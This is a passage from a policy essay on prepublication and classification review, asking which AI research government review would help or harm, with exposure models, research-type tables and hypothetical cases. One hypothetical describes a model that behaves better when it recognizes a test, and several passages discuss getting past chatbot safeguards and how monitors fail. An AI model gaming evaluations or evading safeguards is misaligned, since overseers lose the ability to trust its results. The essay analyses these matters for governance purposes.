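Since Richard Nixon, presidents have threatened in their orders to punish officials who overclassify, and the current order covers negligence as well as deliberate abuse. But according to Goitein, agencies have no regular way of detecting overclassification, and nobody has ever faced serious consequences for it.

Reviewers can be quick when delay could cause them trouble. The Knight Institute's *Government's Own Documents Show Prepublication Review Broken* reports that Hillary Clinton's book cleared review in eight weeks and former FBI director James Comey's in seven, while Mark Fallon, a veteran Navy investigator, waited nearly eight months. Someone had warned the people handling Clinton's manuscript that a late reply might bring a call from a high-level official. These three books show that reviewers could sometimes finish a book in two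 months, but they don't prove favoritism, since Fallon's may have been harder to clear.

Some secrecy has even pettier causes. The CIA's 1976 study of classification, quoted in Unredacted, describes an office that routinely added highly restricted material to its reports so that a fast in-house press could print them the same day. Without that material, the reports would have gone to the ordinary printing shop, which meant waiting about a day.

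A cautious reviewer is sometimes right, because a delayed paper can still come out later but nobody can take back a published recipe for a dangerous virus. If one release in a hundred would be catastrophic, holding all hundred may be worth it. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification*, from a bipartisan inquiry in the 1990s, described a growing view that agencies should stop trying to avoid every risk and concentrate on protecting whatever would do the most damage if lost. Under that approach, reviewers would have to release some papers they are slightly worried about, and few will do so unless their superiors promise to back them when a reasonable decision turns out badly.

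### More reviewers and secret rules

Referral to other agencies makes the delay worse because a paper has to wait for the slowest of them. If each agency has an 80% chance of answering within 30 days, the chance that four agencies working independently all do so is about 41%. The wait is longer still if each agency starts only after the one before it has finished.

Referral also makes mistakes harder to correct. When the CIA demanded that a sentence be cut from Michael Richter's manuscript, he had to appeal to the Pentagon, which could ask the CIA to reconsider but apparently didn't have to, according to the Knight Institute. Independent appeals aren't always quick, either. The government has a panel for people who want old documents declassified, and more than half of the panel's cases were there because an agency had missed its own deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of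 Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

A long wait also discourages authors from challenging mistakes. Timothy Edgar told the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland that he accepted disputed cuts to his book partly because further delay would have made some of his analysis outdated.

Authors cannot point out mistakes in a rule they have never seen. The patent office's current list of sensitive subjects is secret, and so was the 2026 framework for previewing AI models. The Knight Institute found that the CIA has refused to give authors copies of the secrecy agreements they signed, although the agreements usually aren't classified. Some secrecy about criteria is reasonable, because an adversary could learn what to look for from a detailed list of forbidden results. But officials could publish the general standard, the deadline and the route of appeal without giving that away.

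Agencies have also been slow to learn from decisions that went against them. Between 1996 and 2015 the declassification panel examined about 2,400 documents and released more information from about 1,800 of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). The article found little sign that the CIA or the Pentagon had changed their habits as a result, and its author waited about six years for a decision on two of his own appeals. The rules have since become firmer, and ISOO now says agencies must incorporate the panel's precedents into their guidance.

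### How often are reviewers wrong?

The panel released more material from three-quarters of the documents it reviewed. That share can't be treated as reviewers' general error rate, because few people appeal weak cases and many of the documents were decades old.

Insiders have estimated how much classification is needless, but none of them had measured it, and their estimates vary too widely to settle the matter. A senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%, while one of Ronald Reagan's national security staff thought that only 10% of classification protected real secrets. In 1970, a Pentagon science task force thought the government could cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%.

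In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained software on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. It identified 90% of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11% of the others, so officials classified cables fairly consistently. Among the software's mistakes, the researchers found many cables that officials had marked too high and others they had marked too low. President Jimmy Carter had promised an open foreign policy, but the share of secret cables barely changed in his first two years. That fits the argument about incentives, though diplomats may also have kept handling equally sensitive subjects.

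Souza and colleagues also complained that nobody had run a controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what to classify. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, later tested some of its own trained reviewers. In one experiment, seven reviewers read full-length documents about a weapon system, some with a computer's suggested classification and some without. Correct suggestions raised their accuracy on classified documents by an average of 100%.

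Stites and colleagues withheld the underlying accuracy figures for security reasons. But accuracy can double only from 50% or less, so at least some reviewers, working without help, must have marked half or more of their classified documents wrongly. To count as right, they had to choose both the correct level and the correct category, which is harder than deciding whether a document is secret at all. The group was tiny and the task artificial, but the experiment suggests that even trained specialists with a written guide make many mistakes. A reviewer of AI research would have no such guide for a new discovery.

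### Insiders, silence and rediscovery

Review works best when an honest author doesn't realize a paper is dangerous. Most of the important secrets in these cases got out in other ways.

Some insiders, such as Klaus Fuchs, gave secrets away. Prepublication review could not have stopped Fuchs, but tighter control of who saw the secrets might have. Needless secrecy makes that control harder, because more people then need clearances to do ordinary jobs. More than four million people hold a clearance, according to Goitein.

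In 2026, insiders seem to have revealed only that a secret existed, and nobody published the attacks themselves. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times' account, in which people familiar with the matter said the NSA had asked both companies to confine further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

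Outsiders can also infer from silence that something is being kept secret, as Georgy Flerov did in 1942, though the Soviets learned the details from spies. Flerov was a lieutenant in the Soviet forces at the time, and commanders recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

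Reviewers cause the silence, so they have some control over this. They can keep clearing harmless papers on a sensitive subject, and they can ask authors to remove a paragraph instead of holding the whole paper.

Independent rediscovery took weeks for fission neutrons and between two and sixteen years for four secret discoveries in cryptography. Reviewers cannot prevent it, but they can estimate how soon it will happen and set the delay to match. The cost of the experiment and the number of groups already working on the problem are reasonable guides, and specialists in the field can usually judge both.

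### How long are defenders exposed?

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how delay and rediscovery affect people who have something to fix. Suppose a laboratory discovers a weakness in a widely used system and publishes it after *H* months. Rivals would find the weakness after *R* months if it stayed secret, but they learn of it at once if the laboratory publishes first. Defenders need *F* months to fix it once someone tells them.

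Exposure is the time between rivals learning of the weakness and defenders fixing it. If defenders get no early warning, they finish fixing it in month *H* + *F*. Rivals learn of it in month *R* or month *H*, whichever comes first. Exposure is therefore *H* + *F* minus the smaller of *R* and *H*.

| Policy | *H* | *R* | *F* | Rivals know from month | Defenders finish in month | Months of exposure |
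|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Hold for a year and tell nobody | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| Hold for a year but warn defenders at the start | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Hold for a year and tell nobody, with slower rivals | 12 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Hold for a year but warn defenders, with slower rivals | 12 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

If nobody warns the defenders, secrecy can postpone the exposure but cannot make it shorter than *F*. Every month of secrecy after rivals have found the weakness adds a month of exposure. A reviewer who holds a paper for a year without telling the people who could fix the problem is relying on nobody else finding it.

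A private warning at the start lets defenders finish in month *F* whatever happens to the paper, and further secrecy after that protects nobody. If the warning leaked after a month, exposure would rise from three months to five. If it leaked immediately, exposure would be six months, the same as if the laboratory had published at once.

How much secrecy helps depends heavily on how long the repair takes. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) examined 937 software flaws that makers learned about with no time left to prepare. In one of its main databases, makers patched 71% of the flaws the same day and took more than 90 days to patch only about 2%. A short period of secrecy is enough for flaws like these, but replacing a cipher takes years. If *F* is 24 months and *R* is still 3, publishing at once gives 24 months of exposure, and holding the paper while warning defenders gives 21. Secrecy helps, but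 most of the danger remains unless defenders also work faster.

*R* is the hardest number to know, and it is better treated as a weekly chance of rediscovery than as a fixed date. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, points out that people have more time to rediscover a flaw when it takes longer to patch. A slow repair therefore gives rivals more chances to find the flaw and lengthens the exposure if they do.

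The model doesn't account for how many rivals get the attack. Publication makes it available to every criminal, while rediscovery may give it to only one intelligence service. Six months of exposure to everyone could easily be worse than fifteen months of exposure to one cautious service that has an interest in keeping bank transfers working. This is the best argument against publishing immediately, but not against warning defenders.

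Some findings have no fix, so *F* is effectively infinite and no policy can end exposure. Secrecy can only postpone the danger until rivals find the result or someone publishes it. In 2019, OpenAI had no way to protect the public from fluent machine-written propaganda, so withholding GPT-2 only delayed the danger by about six months. The case for secrecy is stronger when there is no fix, because openness would start the harm immediately and give defenders nothing to repair. But officials should then be able to say what they will do with the extra time. For bird flu, they might have stockpiled vaccine, which would have provided a slow fix where there had been none.

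### Where review did best

Review caused the least trouble when a few specialists checked work on a narrow subject and the authors had agreed to be reviewed. The voluntary cryptography scheme of 1981 and Gregory Breit's committee of physicists both worked this way. Anthropic did roughly the same when it asked academics to check its attack on HAWK before publishing.

It also helps to decide in advance when secrecy will end. Breit had not done so, and APS News reports that in 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* was still asking whether he could print the withheld papers, although all their authors wanted them published. The patent orders Gross studied ended when the war did, but today's orders continue until an agency decides to end them.

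These successes came under easy conditions. The world war helped Breit persuade people, the cryptographers of 1981 were a small group, and nobody was using HAWK. Even under these conditions, review may have prevented little harm, as the withheld graphite result suggests.

Expert reviewers are also scarce. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the most advanced AI models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. If he is right, the officials who can best judge a new attack on a cipher work for an agency that might want to use that attack.

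## Which AI research review would help and which it would harm

Because expert reviewers are so scarce, a review office would have to choose which AI papers they should review. The dispute over GPT-2 led to a useful guide for making that choice. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a result does more to help people who would misuse it or people trying to stop them.

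### When publication helps attackers more

A paper helps an attacker only if they couldn't have got the knowledge elsewhere and have the skill to use it. An intelligence agency may already have the result, while a petty criminal may not be able to follow the paper. Publication makes the most difference to people in between, who could apply a discovery but not make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". Strong research groups benefit most from the idea in a paper, weaker groups from working code, and people who cannot afford to train their own model from a trained one.

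How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. Publishing a software flaw usually helps them, because patches are quick to write and install. Flaws in door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing nuclear research can help defenders even less, since a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbor build a better shelter.

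Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to fix than a software flaw. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases". That judgment leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper could make security worse and still be worth publishing.

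The framework fits the cryptographic findings of 2026 well. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, which nobody was using yet. The laboratories withheld their methods for attacking cryptography that is now in use and that, like physical locks, will be slow to replace.

Some researchers now publish their measurements but withhold their tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examined how people can plant public posts to influence the answers of AI search engines. The researchers published their results because companies already sell this kind of manipulation, so defenders had more to learn from the results than manipulators did. They withheld the templates for generating the posts. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) used real software flaws in its tests. The researchers reported the flaws privately and published only anonymized results. They also withheld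 the patches, presumably because a patch can show where the flaw is. Without these details, outsiders cannot rerun the experiment.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released code or prompts, and only eight gave defenders specific help, such as reporting a flaw or limiting who could get the tools. Recognizing the danger evidently did not stop authors from releasing their tools, since 19 of the 27 papers that released material acknowledged that others might misuse the work, compared with 12 of the 27 that released nothing. The papers that withheld material were no more likely to help defenders, as each group contained four of the eight helpful papers.

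*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests that defenses are scarce partly because the field tends to reward attacks and often expects more of a defense before counting it as a strong contribution. A review office could remove attacks from papers, but that would not produce the missing defenses.

### Who does secrecy delay?

Secrecy delays only the people who have no other way to get the result. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this mathematically for AI model releases, and much of the analysis applies to papers too. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each have a constant chance per year of finding a substitute for whatever the laboratory withholds. In his baseline, this takes attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years, because attackers can steal, or buy access through intermediaries.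 After one year, secrecy would still be delaying about 50% of the defenders but only 39% of the attackers.

These rates are assumptions, and Commey warns that the result does not by itself favor release. Casual criminals, who have almost no other route, would gain the most from release.

His model also shows when it helps to give defenders the result first. Suppose attackers find a substitute at rate *λ* per year, defenders finish protecting themselves at rate *μ* per year, and the laboratory publishes after *τ* years. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers have the result by either route is

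*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*).

At Commey's rate for attackers (*λ* = 0.95), defenders with a six-month head start have a 74% chance of finishing in time if they need three months on average (*μ* = 4). If they need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5), as they might when replacing a cipher, the chance falls to 18%. A head start is therefore much more useful for a chatbot's filters than for a bank's encryption, unless the research can be kept secret for much longer than six months.

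### Six types of AI research

The table applies these tests to the main types of AI finding. Individual papers will differ, and many belong in more than one row.

| Type of finding | Who gains from publication | Is there a fix? | How soon would others find it? | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training methods | Every developer, including reckless ones | No | Often within months; longer if proof needs huge experiments | Leave most alone |
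| Tests of dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Officials and defenders from the scores; attackers from the details | Often for cyber, slowly or never for biology | Soon, once the model is available | Publish scores, restrict details |
| Ways to defeat safeguards | Attackers at once; developers if warned | Usually, if the company runs the model itself | Within days or weeks | Warn developers, then publish |
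| Evidence of misaligned behavior | The public, regulators and other developers | Partial | Perhaps never, if the model is unreleased | Publish quickly |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations | Mostly safety researchers | Usually nothing to fix | Varies | Publish, with rare exceptions |
| Alignment methods, which train models to pursue intended aims | All developers | The method is itself a fix | Varies | Publish |

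Training methods that use less computing power seem like natural candidates for review, because no patch can protect against them. The estimate that outsiders could develop about half of them with modest equipment comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which covered only models whose makers had disclosed their methods, and only the first and largest stage of training. Secret methods at the leading companies may need far more computing power to develop. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some advances may not spread because they depend on one company's data or its particular combination of models and hardware.

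AI companies already have a commercial reason to hide the methods that would be hardest to rediscover. Compulsory review would therefore mainly affect universities and the few companies that still publish, whose methods others could more easily rediscover. It also wouldn't stop secrets from spreading in the usual ways. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that an important training secret may fit in a single sentence and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they move between companies. She runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

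Tests of dangerous abilities need more care, especially in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. A model's score on such a test is usually safe to publish. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites research in which current models did much better than human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. Legislators need to know that result, and it doesn't tell anyone how to cause harm. The models' answers could, so a specialist should read them before release.

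When a company runs a model on its own computers, a way around the model's safeguards is the closest thing in AI to an ordinary software flaw. Anthropic, for example, trained a filter against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks. But if people have downloaded the model, its maker cannot recall or update their copies. Skilled users can already remove the safeguards from such models, so withholding another method would mainly hinder casual misusers.

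Evidence of misalignment is the least useful research to attackers and the most important to publish. If a company finds that its unreleased model hides mistakes from supervisors, outsiders can't discover this independently because they don't have the model, and the company has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Only narrow details are worth withholding, such as exactly how a monitor fails, and an outside reader such as METR can check what was removed.

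Interpretability and alignment research occasionally helps people who want to misuse models. A method that locates the part of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests could help a developer strengthen that part or help someone else remove it. Alignment methods can also make models more capable. The study of computing requirements counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to behave, as an example of algorithmic progress. If reviewers held back all research that makes models more capable, they would also hold back much safety research.

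### Three invented findings at a Pentagon-style office

Suppose Congress created an AI review office with the Pentagon's procedures: a target of 20 business days for technical papers, security and policy review, referrals to other agencies, and appeals that require proof of an earlier official release. The Pentagon applies policy review to official papers and the appeal rule to private ones, but a new office might well copy both. Suppose the office then receives three hypothetical papers.

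Suppose a company submits a paper on a way to train models with 30% less computing power. The security reviewer finds nothing classified in it, since nobody in government has worked on the method. She can't easily describe the damage publication would do, because that depends on what other people later build. But she doesn't want to be the person who cleared the paper, so she refers it to the NSA, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department.

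The paper stalls there because each agency can imagine a foreign rival using the method, and the Department of Defense's 2024 memorandum would let them take up to 24 weeks without explaining the delay in writing. The agencies may also misjudge the paper's importance. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the office has no computers to test the method at scale. If the office refuses permission, the company has no earlier official release to cite in an appeal.

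**A flaw in a deployed safeguard.** A university researcher finds a reliable way past the filters of three popular chatbots. The companies need to hear about it the same day. But under the Pentagon's guidance, even a private warning counts as public disclosure, so she has to wait for permission. If the review office meets its target, the companies learn of the flaw four weeks later. In that time, they could have repaired it and tested the repair.

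The office might then cut the working example from her paper. That could be sensible for the public version, but the companies' engineers need the example to check their fix. The Pentagon's possible decisions all concern public release, and none provides for sending the full text only to the people who can fix the problem.

**A model that deceives its testers.** A company under a government contract finds that its model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Officials have already previewed the model, and several agencies use it. A paper on the finding could stall before it reaches the review office, because the Department of Defense's 2014 instruction has the submitting organization check the text against its own policy position. Even if the paper passes that check, a policy reviewer can still object.

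The security reviewer has a better objection, which is that developers may include public test questions in training data, and later models may then learn to recognize the test. The paper should be published without the questions. A cautious office might hold the whole paper instead, and the agencies would keep trusting a model whose test results were misleading. Unlike the training method, this finding would probably not appear in someone else's paper a few months later.

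### What happens when papers arrive faster than decisions

All three papers assume an office that keeps up with its work. If it instead receives 60 papers a week and decides 50, the backlog grows by ten a week, and 520 papers are waiting after a year. A paper submitted then waits 520 ÷ 50 = 10.4 weeks before anyone starts reading it, and referrals add to that. After two years, the wait is nearly 21 weeks.

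If the office hired enough reviewers to decide 60 papers a week, the backlog would stop growing but stay at 520 papers. To clear it within six months, the office would have to decide 80 a week, 60% more than it could at the start.

An AI model can become outdated during a ten-week review. When Toner testified on April 22, 2026, she gave GPT-5.4 as an example of a frontier model. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, just over nine weeks later. A safety study of GPT-5.4 submitted on the day of the hearing would still have been in the queue.

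Sixty papers a week is also a very low estimate for the whole field. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, or about 400 a week. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. If 20,000 of them each wrote one paper a year, the office would receive about 385 a week. At 50 decisions a week, it could review only about one in eight, so the rules would have to exempt most papers. Authors might still submit harmless papers if clearance protected them from prosecution.

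Scher suggests that automated classifiers could speed up the checking. The Pentagon is trying something similar to vet the foreign ties of the professors it funds. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the software could misread research partnerships in ways that hide real espionage unless people make the final judgment. Software could probably pick out the obviously harmless papers, but the surprising ones would still need a specialist.

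### Four ways to organize review

An AI review system could take several forms, and the Pentagon's is only one of them.

| Design | Reviewers' expertise | Foreign staff | Appeal | Conflicts of interest | Open-weight work abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory clearance | Strong on ciphers at the NSA, thin elsewhere | May lose access to drafts | Essential, and slow under Pentagon rules | Agencies may want to use or hide a finding | Outside its reach |
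| Voluntary review with a deadline | The same officials, with outside help | Little effect if authors may ignore the advice | Hardly needed, since the author decides | Agencies can advise but cannot suppress | Foreign authors may join but rarely would |
| Coordinated disclosure through an independent body | Can recruit specialists for each subject | Can take part | A second panel can settle disputes over timing | Depends on who pays for it | Can warn foreign developers |
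| Restricted sharing among vetted researchers | High, if the vetting is good | Some wait for vetting or a licence | Needed by people refused access | Whoever controls access can exclude critics | Others may publish the same result |

Compulsory clearance is the only design that can block publication without the author's consent, and it has the most serious side effects. Authors could lose the exemption from export controls for fundamental research, and the government would need a new law that could survive a First Amendment challenge.

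A voluntary system needs a rule that lets an author publish if the review office has not replied after, say, 30 days. The Pentagon's review office already accepts voluntary submissions from people outside the department, but it never treats silence as consent, so a laboratory would be unwise to send it anything urgent.

Voluntary systems also have trouble attracting the people who most need them. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to improve security at AI companies, from legal mandates to self-regulation. They expected mandates to secure the most compliance but impose the heaviest burden, and voluntary programs to secure the least compliance but impose the lightest burden. The same would probably be true of prepublication review. Legal protection for authors who take the advice would give companies some reason to participate,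 as it does at the Pentagon.

An independent disclosure body would suit safeguard flaws best. It would receive the full finding, pass it to every affected developer and set a publication date based on how long the repair should take. The outside cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers did part of this job in one case. A permanent body would need steady funding, and the source of that funding could compromise its independence. If the AI companies paid for it, it might set generous deadlines for them. If the NSA paid, foreign developers would have little reason to trust it.

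Such a body could adopt the Pentagon's reporting requirement. The 2024 memorandum requires each part of the department that runs its own reviews to send the central review office an annual report on when each submission arrived, where reviewers referred it, what they decided and how any appeal ended. An AI body could publish the same data without author names or paper titles, so that outsiders could see whether reviews were getting slower.

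Restricted sharing makes most sense for biology, where there may be no fix to wait for. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that trusted institutions use sensitive AI research systems only through monitored cloud services, which would verify each user's identity and keep detailed records. In the bird flu dispute, a service like this could have let a flu specialist in Indonesia consult the withheld data without taking a copy, though lawyers would still have had to decide whether that access counted as an export.

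Access that is too narrow also does harm. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites an argument that outside evaluators miss more problems when a company limits their access and time. A vetting system should therefore admit skeptics, including foreign ones.

### Proposals to secure the laboratories

Most current security proposals are about theft, which review can do little to prevent. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026, according to Toner, Linwei Ding was found guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. Neither theft required a published paper. The four approaches that Mitch and colleagues compare would make such thefts harder through measures such as audits and inspections. *Eight Ways the President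 Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) recommends treating the companies' security as the federal government's responsibility, which would presumably also make theft harder.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of high-risk training secrets. It lists the Invention Secrecy Act, the "born secret" doctrine and prior restraint as precedents to study, though their record is not encouraging.

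Toner draws a more useful line. She wants the companies to protect their models, training methods and data, but to tell the public, the government or an auditor what their models can do, what goals they are training the models to pursue, why they think their precautions are adequate, and how far they have automated their own research. She points out that the two lists hardly overlap. This undercuts the claim that companies must stay silent about safety to protect their trade secrets.

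IFP also wants companies to share information about trends in automated research. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could pay for some of the expertise that a review office would lack. IFP would judge new policies partly by whether they penalize cautious laboratories or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Voluntary review could penalize cautious laboratories if they waited for an answer while careless ones published, and compulsory review could easily create such a regulator.

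Existing laws mostly protect employees who report illegal conduct, but it may be legal for a company to bury a paper showing that its model deceives people. Toner supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill, and says it would make it much easier for employees to share such concerns. Any law on prepublication review would need an exception so that an employee could take a blocked finding to Congress without it counting as an unauthorized release.

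### The case for review and the case against it

The best argument for review is that individual researchers are badly placed to decide alone whether to publish. Frédéric Joliot published in 1939 partly because he expected others to do so, and a researcher today can always say that someone else will soon release the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A common rule can change the outcome even when one person's restraint would make no difference. The stakes are also rising because AI systems can now produce new findings faster than people can consider their consequences.

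Company managers already decide what their employees may publish, so rejecting government review would not leave that choice to the scientists. A narrow public system with deadlines and an outside appeal could be fairer, and it would give officials early notice of findings that require a response.

However, a review office would have the most power over the research that least needs review. It could delay a university's paper on deceptive models, but it could not stop a laboratory abroad from releasing a cheaper training method or a model that anyone can download. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that controls on algorithms and similar breakthroughs would probably not work for long and would carry "extreme risks of abuse", and accepts them only in very narrow and dangerous areas. Scher, who wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI research, also warns that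 bad actors could use such checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

Computer security offers some evidence that openness is tolerable. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts how companies in that field argued for years that transparency would hurt innovation. The field became more open anyway, and the industry does not appear to have suffered badly. The comparison is weakest for biology, because a software company can patch its product after a mistake, but a health ministry may have no vaccine.

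Supporters of review can answer many of these objections by limiting it to a few kinds of detail, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, and letting authors publish everything else. Foreign research is a harder problem for them, because if laboratories in several countries can produce the same result, an American review office can at best delay its spread.
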